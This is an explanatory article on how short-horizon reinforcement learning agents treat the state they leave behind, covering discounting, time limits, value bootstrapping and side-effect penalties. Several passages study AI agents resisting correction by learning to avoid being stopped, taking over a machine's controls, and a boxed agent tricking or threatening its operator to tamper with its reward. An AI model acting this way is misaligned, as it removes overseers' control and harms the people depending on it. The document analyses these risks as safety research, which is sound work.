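# Making short-horizon reinforcement learning agents care about the state they leave behind

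## What does a short-horizon agent ignore about the state it leaves behind?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The agent acts in an environment, which may be a simulated robot, a company's file system or a real machine. At each step the agent picks an action, the environment moves from one state to another, and a reward function assigns a number, the reward, to that change. Designers write the reward function so that doing the task well earns a high total, and training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for picking actions, to increase that total.

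An agent is usually trained in episodes, the stretches of interaction over which its reward is added up. The end state is the condition of the environment when an episode stops. In a simulator, a reset erases the end state, so it has no later effects. A real machine does not reset and someone goes on using it, but an agent that has learned to maximise the episode's total reward has no direct incentive to leave the machine in good condition.

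### How far ahead an agent looks

The quantity that training maximises is the expected return. Counted from step t, the return is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where each R is the reward at one step and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. An agent with γ near 0 is short-sighted, and an agent with γ near 1 gives later rewards almost their full weight. Discounting also has a technical use, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains: if rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, the return stays finite even when the task never ends.

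*Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) restates an old result that discounting an endless task is equivalent to stopping it at random, with probability 1 − γ at each step. With γ = 0.95, that probability is one in twenty, so the agent can expect about twenty steps. This average, 1/(1 − γ), is the effective horizon. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives the example of an agent that acts every tenth of a second, whose effective horizon at γ = 0.95 is only two seconds.

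The effective horizon is a rule of thumb, and other definitions give different horizons for the same agent. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* uses the delay at which a reward has lost half its weight, which is about 14 steps for γ = 0.95. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon as the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction of the total weight. If that fraction is one per cent, the horizon for γ = 0.95 is 90 steps.

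Changing the discount factor γ can change which plan is best. In an example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent can take 10 units now, or gain 50 at the next step and lose 50 at the step after that. The delayed plan is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. At lower values the agent discounts the gain too heavily to prefer the delayed plan, and at higher values the later loss cancels most of the gain.

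Discounting makes the future fade, whereas a time limit cuts it off. For an episode of T steps the return is

$$G_{t:T} = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t-1} R_T$$

and any reward after step T has a weight of zero, whatever γ is. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent with this objective may learn to take more risks as the limit approaches.

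### When the episode stops and the world does not

Whether the cut-off does any harm depends on why the episode stopped. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a standard library of training environments, uses "termination" for an episode ended by the state itself, typically because the agent has succeeded or failed, and "truncation" for one ended by a time limit although the world could have gone on. The paper's example is a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish line is a termination, the agent can ignore a crash that would come just after it, because that crash will never happen. If it is a truncation, the agent should drive as though the race continued, giving up some speed in the last lap to keep the car on the track.

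OpenAI Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, did not clearly separate the two signals. Newer software such as *Jaxnasium* (2026) reports them separately. Jaxnasium also keeps the last observation of each finished episode, so a learning algorithm can still estimate what would have come next.

Pardo and colleagues built a very small problem to show what an agent learns from a hard cut-off. The agent starts in a safe state, where it can stay for no reward. It can also jump, for a reward of 1, into a trap that has no exit and gives a reward of -1 at every later step. With a fixed time limit, the best policy is to wait until the final step and then jump, because the episode ends before the trap gives any penalty. The agent can learn this policy only if it can tell how much time remains. Otherwise, the best it can do is stay put.

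The same thing happened in a standard robotics benchmark, where Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot in 300-step episodes and gave it the remaining time as an input. The robot learned to hop forward efficiently and then throw itself forward just before time ran out, because it was rewarded for distance. It would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. Training had worked correctly, since this is the right behavior for a 300-step task.

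*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a geometric series to bound the part of the return that lies beyond the cut-off. If no single reward exceeds r in size, this part can be as large as r/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, that is a hundred times the largest possible one-step reward, which in a short episode may be more than everything the agent earns before the cut-off.

### A machine to maintain

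In an invented example, an agent services a machine for one episode and has three plans. It can take a shortcut that looks like good work but ruins the machine, work carefully, or take over the machine's controls.

| Plan | Reward within the episode | Reward the machine yields per step afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | 0 |
| Careful work | 8 | 1 |
| Taking over the controls | 7 | 1.5 |

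If the agent does nothing, the machine keeps producing 1 unit a step. Careful work preserves that output, the shortcut destroys it, and the takeover raises it to 1.5 units a step.

The end of the service visit is a truncation, because the machine is still there the next morning. If training treats it as a termination instead, the agent compares only 10, 8 and 7, and takes the shortcut. In the twenty steps after the agent leaves, the machine would yield nothing after the shortcut, 20 units after careful work and 30 after the takeover. These figures, shown in the right-hand column, don't enter the agent's return, so changing them would not change its choice.

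The agent would work carefully if careful work earned a reward of 11 within the episode, so it has no preference for causing damage. A designer who knows about a particular kind of damage, and can detect it before the episode ends, can subtract a penalty for it from the reward. The difficulty is damage that shows up later or that nobody thought to look for.

### Why designers shorten horizons anyway

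The obvious remedy is to have the agent count later steps too. Many people who work on AI safety are wary of this, because an agent with a lot of reward still to come also has a reason to seek power, so that it can protect and increase its access to that reward. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Having money and not being switched off both contribute to that ability. The paper proves theorems about when having more power is advantageous.

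*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) shows the link between future reward and resistance to correction in practice. An expert could stop a policy when it was about to go wrong. When training treated each stop as a termination, the policy learned to avoid being stopped, even with the reward for interventions set to zero, because a stop cut it off from all the other reward it could have collected. The policy also became much worse at its task. The researchers' remedy was to treat a stop as a truncation and keep estimating the value of the state that followed, so that a stop no longer counted as the loss of all future reward.

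A short horizon addresses the problem by leaving the agent little or no future reward to lose. Writers on AI safety call an agent myopic if it optimises only its current task and does not try to influence what happens later, which is roughly the definition on the Alignment Forum. Training each action on an overseer's immediate approval is a related idea.

Barak and Edelman make a broader case for systems of this kind in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They distinguish work that people can judge on its own merits when it is finished, such as a program or a bridge design, from strategies whose value becomes clear only after years, such as how to run a company. They expect most of the value of AI to come from the first kind. They think extra intelligence helps less with long-range strategy, because the world is too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead, and that people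 with short-term AI tools could compete with an AI that has long-term plans. They argue that systems with only short-term goals cannot, by design, have the goal of taking over the world, though they may still be risky in other ways. This argument assumes that a system trained on short tasks ends up with short-term goals, but which goals a system ends up with is a separate question from what its training rewards.

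### The boxed agent

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) gives the most thorough treatment of the idea, though a theoretical one. It describes an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. No information leaves the room while the door is shut. If anyone presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and its remaining steps earn no reward.

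The agent chooses its actions to maximise only the current episode's reward. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, and by then the operator has already given all of that episode's rewards. Power over the outside world is therefore useless to the agent, so any power it seeks is limited to the room.

Cohen and colleagues found a gap in this reasoning. The operator's reward is stored as a number in the computer's memory, and a capable agent might suspect that the stored number is its actual reward. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process that alters the memory after the operator has left the room. If nobody has tampered with the memory before, nothing in the agent's experience contradicts the suspicion.

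One proposal tries to close the gap by penalising the agent's hypotheses about the world for the memory they need during an episode. A hypothesis that uses ℓ cells of memory gets a starting weight proportional to βˡ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. A small β favours hypotheses in which the outside world stands still until the episode is over, and an agent that believes this sees nothing to gain by interfering with the world. A theorem shows that as β shrinks towards zero, the probability approaches 1 that, from some episode onwards, the agent plans only with hypotheses in which its reward does not depend on outside events that its own actions in that episode set off. A companion theorem shows that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor it consults while learning, so the short horizon does not stop it from becoming competent.

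The safety theorem needs several things to be true:

- The true description of the world, and the mentor's true policy, are among the hypotheses with which the agent begins.
- Any accurate hypothesis that routes the reward through the outside world needs more memory than the true one.
- The room really is sealed, and nobody has tampered with the computer.

The assumption about memory is the hardest to check. In a later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) looked at ten environments from a public leaderboard and found that successful agents tended to use wider neural networks in environments with more variables. They call this evidence preliminary. A closer test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it, but they found no data for that.

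The guarantee also holds only in the long run. For the period before the agent has settled on harmless hypotheses, Cohen and colleagues offer informal reasons for optimism. The main one is that the agent would learn very early that it gets no more reward once the door opens, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. Nobody could build the agent as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world many times over.

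### One cut, two effects

Cohen and colleagues consider whether the boxed agent might threaten the operator with harm outside the room to get a high reward. They observe that it would have no incentive to call the harm off afterwards, because it "doesn't care about the outside world". They do not think the danger is great, since the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing once outside. A milder form of this indifference affects ordinary answers, because the agent gains from convincing the operator that a solution works, and whether it does work matters to the agent only as far as the operator can tell.

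In this design, the short episode removes the agent's motive to influence the outside world, and the sealed room removes most of its means of doing so. The maintenance agent has no sealed room, because its job is to change a machine that other people depend on. The same is true of any agent that edits files, sends messages or runs commands. With short episodes and no sealed room, an agent has nothing to gain from power after the episode ends, but it can do lasting damage without losing any reward.

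In the maintenance example, the shortcut loses 1 unit a step and the takeover gains half a unit a step, both after the episode ends. If the designer hides those later steps from the agent, it has no reason to take over the controls, but it also has no reason to leave the machine in working order, and revealing the steps again restores both reasons.

Researchers have proposed five kinds of method for restoring the caution. The first adds an estimate of the end state's future reward to the episode's reward. The second scores the end state by what other people can still do in it, or by which other tasks can still be done from it. The third keeps the short horizon for reward but counts safety costs over a longer one and requires them to stay within a budget. The fourth requires the agent to finish in a state from which recovery is still possible. In the fifth, an overseer forecasts an action's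 later consequences while the episode is still running and rewards the agent according to the forecast.

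## What happens when value is carried past the end of the episode?

Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn a value function, V(s), alongside the policy. It estimates the return the agent can still expect from state s if it continues with its current policy. The value function is usually a neural network, called the critic, and the algorithm normally uses it to judge whether an action led somewhere better or worse than expected. The algorithm can also use it to make the end state count. When a time limit stops an episode, the algorithm can add the end state's estimated value to the reward, in place of the rewards the agent would have gone on to collect. Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping.

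### The learning target

After each step, the algorithm nudges its estimate for the state the agent has just left towards a target. If the step earned reward r and led to state s′, the target is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at a true termination} \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit} \end{cases}$$

At a true termination, the target is just the reward, because no rewards follow. At every other step, the target also includes the discounted estimated value of the next state. This is called bootstrapping because the algorithm updates one estimate using another.

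Algorithms of this type already bootstrap at ordinary steps. The proposal changes only the step on which time runs out, where many implementations had used the first line of the formula. Over a whole episode, the value of a state becomes the reward collected before the limit plus the discounted value of the end state:

$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[ G_{t:T} + \gamma^{T-t}\, v(S_T) \mid S_t = s \right]$$

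In the trap problem, the endless penalties in the trap are worth −1/(1 − 0.99), or −100, when γ = 0.99. A jump on the last step still gives a reward of 1, but its target is now 1 + 0.99 × (−100) = −98. Staying put is worth 0, so the agent stays put. This works only if the agent has jumped before the last step in some other episode, giving the algorithm a chance to learn how bad the trap is.

### Bootstrapping or a clock

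Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping at the time limit when the limit is there only to make training easier. For example, a designer may want a robot to walk indefinitely but reset it every few hundred steps so that it meets more varied situations. When the task itself lasts a fixed time, they recommend treating the limit as a real ending and giving the agent the remaining time as an input. An agent trained with neither method gets conflicting targets for the same state, some that include future value and some that don't, and learns an inaccurate average of them.

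The three kinds of agent behaved differently in a small grid world. Reaching one corner earned a reward of 50, reaching the opposite corner earned 20, each move carried a penalty of 1, and an episode lasted at most three steps. The standard agent always headed for the nearer goal, even when it had no time to reach it. The agent with a clock headed for the nearer goal only when it had enough time, and otherwise stayed where it was to avoid the penalty for moving. The bootstrapping agent headed for the more rewarding goal from anywhere on the grid, although no training episode had lasted more than three steps.

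A maintenance visit fits neither recommendation exactly, because the agent's work ends at a fixed time but the machine keeps running. A designer who cares about the machine therefore has reason to bootstrap at the end of the visit. Giving the agent only a clock would help it time its damage, much as a clock helped the hopping robot throw itself forward at the last moment.

### What the experiments found

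Pardo and colleagues tested bootstrapping with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that trains a policy and a critic together. They trained a hopping robot and a two-legged walker in 300-step episodes, then let them run for up to a million steps. The bootstrapping agents did significantly better than standard PPO, which the researchers also trained with the usual 1,000-step limit for comparison. According to the paper's introduction, the hopper learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours, although the introduction gives its training episodes as 200 steps rather than 300.

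In another task, an agent controlled a ball that had to push a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually long enough to reach one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the bootstrapping agent reached far more targets than the standard one.

Later work on walking robots mostly supports the method. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots at once and reset each one after 20 seconds if it had not already fallen. Bootstrapping at these time-outs made the critic more accurate and raised total reward by about 10 to 20 per cent on both flat and rough ground. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) also found significant improvements with a different algorithm, TD3. The gains were clearest for Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated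 bodies that often lasted until the time limit.

The main contrary evidence comes from *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), in which Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 250,000 agents to compare design choices. Special handling of time limits made no apparent difference on five locomotion tasks. They think this is probably because their episodes were long, at 1,000 steps. Episode length can't be the whole explanation, since Reda and colleagues saw gains with the same limit, though the two studies also used different algorithms and simulators. Andrychowicz and colleagues scored agents by reward per episode, which doesn't penalize a robot that would fall over just after the limit.

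Bootstrapping at time limits is still in use. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) included it among several changes that brought the soft actor-critic algorithm up to the level of PPO on seven different legged robots, but they did not test its effect separately.

### A long horizon from short stretches of data

In the training runs of Rudin and colleagues, each robot supplied only 24 steps of experience, about half a second, between policy updates. Their discount factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, or two seconds, and the critic estimated the value of the rewards beyond the 24 collected steps. When an algorithm bootstraps at every cut, how far ahead the agent looks depends on the discount factor rather than on the length of the data-collection window.

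Training on very short episodes can still produce an agent with a long horizon, as the three-step grid world shows. Anyone relying on short episodes to keep an agent myopic therefore has to check how the algorithm handles value at the end of each episode, because that affects what the agent learns to care about.

In practice, both short runs of experience and long horizons can hurt learning. Rudin and colleagues found that learning suffered when each robot supplied fewer than about 25 consecutive steps. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) raised γ from 0.99 to 0.999, which stretches the effective horizon from 100 steps to 1,000, and performance fell in most of their tests. For a simulated humanoid that had to move forward without falling, the four algorithms lost between 42 and 75 per cent of their advantage over random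 behaviour. Subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward made the decline much smaller but did not eliminate it.

### The maintenance example with γ = 0.9

At a discount factor of 0.9, a machine that yields 1 unit per step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 units. The end state is therefore worth 0 after the shortcut, 10 after careful work and 15 after the takeover.

| Plan | Reward within the episode | Value of the end state | Total |
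|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Careful work | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Taking over the controls | 7 | 15 | 22 |

The table does not discount the first step after the visit. The learning target applies one more discount, which changes the totals to 10, 17 and 20.5 but leaves the order the same.

Carrying the value over corrects the original fault, since careful work now scores much higher than the shortcut, but the takeover scores higher than both. With these rewards, no discount factor puts careful work first. At γ = 0.5 all three plans total 10; the shortcut scores highest at any lower value and the takeover at any higher one. If the takeover earned only 5 units during the visit, careful work would score highest for γ between 0.5 and about 0.83. So a safe range exists only for some payoffs, and a designer would need to know the takeover's payoffs in advance to find it.

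Discounting also makes the agent less cautious when damage is slow to appear. Suppose that after the shortcut the machine runs normally for 16 steps and then fails for good. Even a perfect estimate would value its end state at about 8.15 units. That brings the shortcut's total to about 18.15, so it again scores slightly higher than careful work.

### Damage that never enters the estimate

The totals in the table depend on accurate values, which the critic can only learn from experience. If every episode stops at the time limit, the critic has to learn what an end state is worth from episodes in which the agent reached a similar state earlier and carried on. This works well for a robot that is about to fall, because a robot pitching forward at step 300 looks much like one pitching forward at step 100, and the episode continues long enough after step 100 to record the fall.

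Carrying value past the end of the episode fails for damage that takes longer to appear than an episode lasts. Suppose the shortcut wears out a bearing that will break the day after the visit. Because the simulator supplies a new machine for each episode, no episode includes a broken bearing. The critic has learned only from machines that kept producing 1 unit a step, so it values the worn machine at 10, the same as a sound one. The shortcut then totals 20 and careful work totals 18, so the shortcut scores higher even though the algorithm has applied the formula correctly.

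Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that bootstrapping needs reliable predictions, and that an agent with short episodes and a fixed starting point may not explore enough to make them. They suggest varying the starting states. If some visits begin with a worn bearing, the algorithm can observe the resulting failure, lower its estimate for worn bearings, and use that lower estimate whenever a visit ends with one. Varying the starting states helps only with damage the designer thought to include. The agent's observations must also reveal the wear, because the critic can't give different values to machines that produce identical observations.

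Another option is to let the simulation run on. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* describes extending episodes beyond their normal limit, while training a critic, until the reward still to come is too small to matter. Its formula for the extended limit is

$$T^{\text{ext}} = \left\lceil T + \frac{\ln\left(\tau(1-\gamma)/r_{\max}\right)}{\ln \gamma} \right\rceil$$

where τ is the largest error the designer will accept and r_max is the largest possible reward. In the maintenance example, with γ = 0.9 and no later reward above 1.5, another 33 steps leave at most half a unit uncounted. Across 15 simulated robot tasks, the extension reduced the number of steps needed to reach a target performance by 10.4 per cent. It replaces an estimate with an observation, but only where the designer can afford to leave the environment running.

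A software error can also make the agent ignore the state it leaves behind, even when the critic is good. Sabatini and colleagues point out that their simulator normally returns the first state after a reset instead of the last state before it. An algorithm that bootstraps from the state after the reset gives every plan the value of a new machine, 10 units. The totals become 20, 18 and 17, so the agent takes the shortcut. They changed the software to store the state just before the reset, and their algorithm recalculates the stored state's value each time it reuses that experience.

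### Starting the next episode from the state left behind

A more direct solution is to stop resetting the environment. If each visit starts with the machine as the last visit left it, an agent that ruined the machine has to keep working with it in that state, and the lost output becomes part of its experience.

Training becomes harder, however. Wan and colleagues ran four algorithms on five simulated robot tasks without resets, and on versions where each step had a chance of a random reset, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. Overall, the agents learned significantly better policies with the random resets. Without resets, no algorithm learned a reasonable policy in most runs on three of the five tasks. One agent that had to make a humanoid stand up was stuck for long periods in a small range of low, poorly rewarded positions, and a random reset would have moved it out of them.

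*Leave no Trace* (2017) found something similar in a task where the agent had to swing a ball into a cup. It compared two agents that had no outside resets. One kept practising, and the other also learned a second policy for returning to the start. Only the agent with the second policy learned to catch the ball.

Wan and colleagues chose tasks in which the robot could always recover. They left out the hopping robot, which can't stand up again after a fall, because no algorithm can guarantee a good policy if the agent may enter a bad state with no way out. Irreversible damage is thus the hardest kind to learn about in this way, because after experiencing it once, the agent no longer has a working machine with which to do better.

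In their other experiments, a fall did trigger a reset, with a penalty of 10, and some agents learned from the rewards after the reset as well as those before it. In most cases, these agents fell more often than agents trained only on the reward up to the fall, and earned more reward per step. The penalty was small compared with the benefit of a reset. With TD3, the humanoid needed about 112 resets in 10,000 steps when it learned from rewards after the reset, and fewer than one when it did not.

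Higher reset penalties usually led to fewer falls. When Wan and colleagues raised the penalty from 1 to 100, the humanoid trained with soft actor-critic went from about 215 resets to about 2, with almost no loss of other reward. Similarly, if someone else replaces a maintenance agent's broken machines, value carried past the end of the episode would make it careful only if the agent is penalized for the replacements.

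### Whose value is carried over

A standard value function predicts the same reward the agent is training on, and it assumes that the agent will keep acting. Both assumptions suit a walking robot better than the maintenance agent, which leaves while other people go on using the machine. A critic trained this way would estimate the reward the agent itself could earn from the machine if it stayed. It may then give a high score to an end state in which the agent controls the machine, just because the agent could make good use of that control.

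The choice of reward matters too. In the example, the carried value is the machine's output. The takeover counts as an improvement because it raises the output, and the sum leaves out the operators' loss of control.

A designer could instead carry over only a measure of harm. Suppose the harm is the output lost compared with leaving the machine alone. The shortcut then gets a penalty of 10, and the other two plans get none. The totals become 0, 8 and 7, so careful work scores highest. An algorithm can learn this penalty by bootstrapping, just as it learns a value, and can use a separate discount factor for it. Capping the end state's value at 10 would also put careful work first.

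The win is narrow, though, and depends on what the takeover earns during the visit. If the takeover earned 9 units instead of 7, it would come first, because it does not count as harm when harm is measured by lost output. Carrying over harm removes the reward for the extra output, but it discourages the takeover only if the designer counts the loss of control as a harm.

### Language models trained on whole attempts

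Some methods for training language models don't use a value function. One is group relative policy optimisation, which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, a grader scores each finished attempt, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Because the algorithm never estimates the value of a state, it has no V(s′) to add to the score when a step limit stops an attempt.

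In this respect the method resembles older Monte Carlo algorithms, which learn from complete returns and do not bootstrap. Pardo and colleagues note that such algorithms avoid an error in which the values of states the agent had no time to reach affect its estimates for earlier states. But a complete return includes only rewards received before the episode ends. If a language-model agent deletes a backup that nobody needs until the following week, the deletion does not affect the agent's score unless the grader checks for it.

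A designer could train a separate critic for such an agent, but that critic would also need data about what happens later. They could also keep the environment running after the agent's last action and include the results in the score. If neither is practical, the grader has to judge the end state directly, without waiting to see what happens.

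## Can an end state be scored by what others can still do with it?

A grader that has to judge an end state when the episode stops can look at what people can still do from that state. Nobody can put flowers in a broken vase or make parts on a ruined machine, and this is already true at that point. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) built a reward on this idea in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. They argue that side effects, meaning changes the task did not require, matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same environment afterwards. Their method adds an imaginary second task that starts in whatever state the first one ended.

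### The future-task reward

The designer doesn't know what the next task will be, so the algorithm averages over many possible ones. Each consists of reaching a particular goal state, for a reward of 1. The agent's extra reward in state s is

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s), \qquad V_i^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

Here N_i(s) is the number of steps the agent needs to reach goal i from s by the shortest route. With γ = 0.9, a goal two steps away is worth 0.81, and an unreachable goal is worth 0. F(i) is the probability of task i. Krakovna and colleagues use a uniform prior, so every state of the environment is equally likely to be the goal. D(s) is 1 at the end state. At earlier steps it is 1 − γ, the probability of stopping implied by discounting.

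The number β sets the weight of future tasks against the current one. The agent still does the damage if β is too low, and may not do its job at all if β is too high, since most jobs change something permanently. Krakovna and colleagues choose the highest β at which the agent still completes its task. The earlier *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the balance with an omelette. A rule that the starting state must stay reachable would forbid breaking eggs, however much anyone wanted the omelette. With a moderate penalty, the agent would break the eggs but take a slightly longer path to avoid breaking a vase.

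In the maintenance example, suppose there are ten possible future tasks. After careful work the agent could complete any of them in two steps, and after the shortcut it could complete only four. The average value of a future task is 0.81 after careful work and 0.32 after the shortcut. With β = 10, the total reward is 8 + 8.1 = 16.1 for careful work and 10 + 3.2 = 13.2 for the shortcut. The agent receives all of this reward before the episode ends, so its own horizon can stay short.

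This reward can also reflect the bearing wear that a learned value function missed. If the description of each state includes the bearing's condition, an agent that wears the bearing out can no longer reach any state with a sound one, so its score drops before anything breaks. The agent can therefore learn that wear is irreversible without ever seeing a breakdown. However, the uniform prior does not distinguish important losses from trivial ones. A permanent scratch on the casing could lower the score as much as the worn bearing does, because it also makes half the possible states unreachable. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the task distribution from human feedback, but leave this to later work.

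### Taking the sushi off the belt

The basic version of the reward gives the agent a reason to stop other people from using things up. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a conveyor belt and a customer eats it if it reaches the end. The agent's task is only to walk to a goal square. But once the customer has eaten the dish, no future task can involve it, so the agent gets more reward by going out of its way to take the dish off the belt.

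They call this an interference incentive and define it relative to a baseline policy, a default course of action such as doing nothing. The agent has this incentive if some policy earns more than the baseline policy when the reward for the current task is removed and only the auxiliary reward remains.

A world with two states is enough to produce the problem. In state 0 the dish is uneaten, and in state 1 it is gone for good. The baseline policy lets the world move from 0 to 1, but the agent can also hold it in state 0, from which both states remain reachable. Holding it there earns more auxiliary reward whenever

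$$F(0) > (1-\gamma)\,F(1)$$

With γ = 0.99, this is true unless a future task that needs state 1 is at least a hundred times as likely as one that needs state 0. Under a uniform prior it is always true.

### Credit for what was possible anyway

The remedy is to compare the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy from the start of the episode for the same number of steps. Both then set off for the same future goal, and the agent gets credit only when both have arrived. If s′ is the reference agent's state, the value of future task i becomes

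$$V_i^*(s, s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\, N_i(s'))}\right]$$

In a deterministic environment, where each action has only one possible result, this is the smaller of the two agents' values. If the reference agent did nothing, the customer has eaten the dish, so the reference agent can never complete a task that needs it. Such a task is then worth nothing to the real agent either, so it gains nothing by saving the dish.

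Krakovna and colleagues prove that the correction removes interference incentives in every deterministic environment. Their proof is that the slower of the two agents can't arrive before the reference agent does, so no policy can earn more auxiliary reward than the baseline policy.

In this deterministic case the reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability, the measure in the 2018 paper. There, Krakovna and colleagues had used a penalty instead of a reward:

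$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\left(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\right)$$

R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline state, and states that have become easier to reach do not offset it. A related method, attainable utility preservation, penalises gains in ability as well as losses.

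The baseline represents what happens by default, which may be bad, so it suits an agent that should avoid disturbing its surroundings better than one whose job is to repair them. If a machine would have failed without service, every task that needs it is worth nothing under the corrected reward, so the agent loses no auxiliary reward if it repairs the machine and then breaks it again. Only the reward for the repair task can then protect the machine. It is also not always clear what doing nothing means for an agent that other systems already depend on, and Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of baseline open.

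The proof does not extend to environments with chance events. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time. If the algorithm simulates the real and reference agents separately, an agent that does nothing gets credit for tasks involving the vase only when the vase survives in both simulations, which happens 81 per cent of the time. Guarding the vase raises this to 90 per cent, so the agent again has a reason to interfere. If the same chance events happened in both simulations, the figure would be 90 per cent whether or not the agent guarded the vase.

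Krakovna and colleagues propose this kind of matching, in which the reference agent meets the same visitor on the same day. A simulator can do it by reusing its random seed, the number that fixes its chance events. The researchers don't know how to do it outside a simulator.

### The open door

The baseline can start at the beginning of the episode or restart at every step. The second option compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Krakovna and colleagues show why the choice matters with an example of an agent that has to leave a house to go to a store. It must open the door to get out, and the wind will knock over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door behind it.

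With a baseline that restarts at every step, the algorithm has to simulate what would happen later if the agent did nothing more, or it would miss delayed damage. When the agent opens the door, this simulation predicts a broken vase, and the agent receives a penalty. At the next step, the door is already open and doing nothing would lead to a broken vase, so walking away adds no further penalty. Closing the door would take time and would not remove the earlier penalty, so the agent does better by leaving it open.

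If the baseline runs from the start of the episode, the reference agent never opens the door, so the vase stays intact. The real agent therefore loses reward if the vase breaks, which gives it a reason to close the door.

The 2018 paper had recommended restarting the baseline at every step, because a baseline from the start of the episode can lead an agent to undo its own work. In its example, an agent is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to match the baseline outcome. By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues preferred to accept this risk and address it in the task reward, by rewarding the agent for every state in which the vase is intact. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still restarts the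 baseline at every step, so that the agent isn't penalized several times for the same action.

The door example is more relevant to the maintenance agent, because much of the damage a service visit can do comes from things left undone at the end, such as a panel left open or a safety catch left off.

### Results in small grid worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the reward in five grid worlds, where an agent moves one square at a time or stays put:

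- In Sushi, the agent can take the customer's dish off the belt.
- In Vase, the shortest path to the goal runs through a vase.
- In Box, the agent has to push a box out of its way. The quickest push leaves the box stuck in a corner, and a slightly longer route leaves it movable.
- In the two Soko-coin worlds, the agent collects two or three coins from among as many boxes, and can save time by pushing boxes into places from which it can't retrieve them.

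All the agents used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. Some received a reversibility reward, which rewarded them for being able to return to the starting state. Others received the future-task reward, with or without the baseline. The future-task reward had an exact version, which tracked every state separately, and an approximate version, which used a small neural network to estimate how easily the agent could get from any state to any goal. The table shows the average number of interferences or side effects per episode over the last 1,000 training episodes. The future-task results are averages over 10 random seeds for the exact agents and 50 for the approximate ones.

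| Auxiliary reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future task, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future task, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future task, approximate, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
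| Future task, approximate, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility reward failed wherever the task required an irreversible step. In Box, whichever way the agent pushes the box, it ends up on the far side and can't restore the original arrangement. It loses the whole reversibility reward even if it avoids the corner, so the reward doesn't discourage pushing the box there. The same happens in Soko-coin, where collecting a coin removes it permanently. The reversibility agent left the sushi alone only because the belt keeps moving whatever the agent does, so its auxiliary reward was always zero.

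The exact future-task agent with a baseline made no mistakes in any world where it could run, but it ran out of memory with three boxes. The approximate version got worse as the worlds became more complicated. It caused 12 per cent as many side effects as an agent with no auxiliary reward in Vase, 22 per cent in Box, and about 27 and 35 per cent in the two Soko-coin worlds. This is discouraging because the method would need approximation in any realistic environment. However, the network was tiny, with one hidden layer of 30 units in each of its two halves, and the Soko-coin runs were a tenth as long as the exact agent's.

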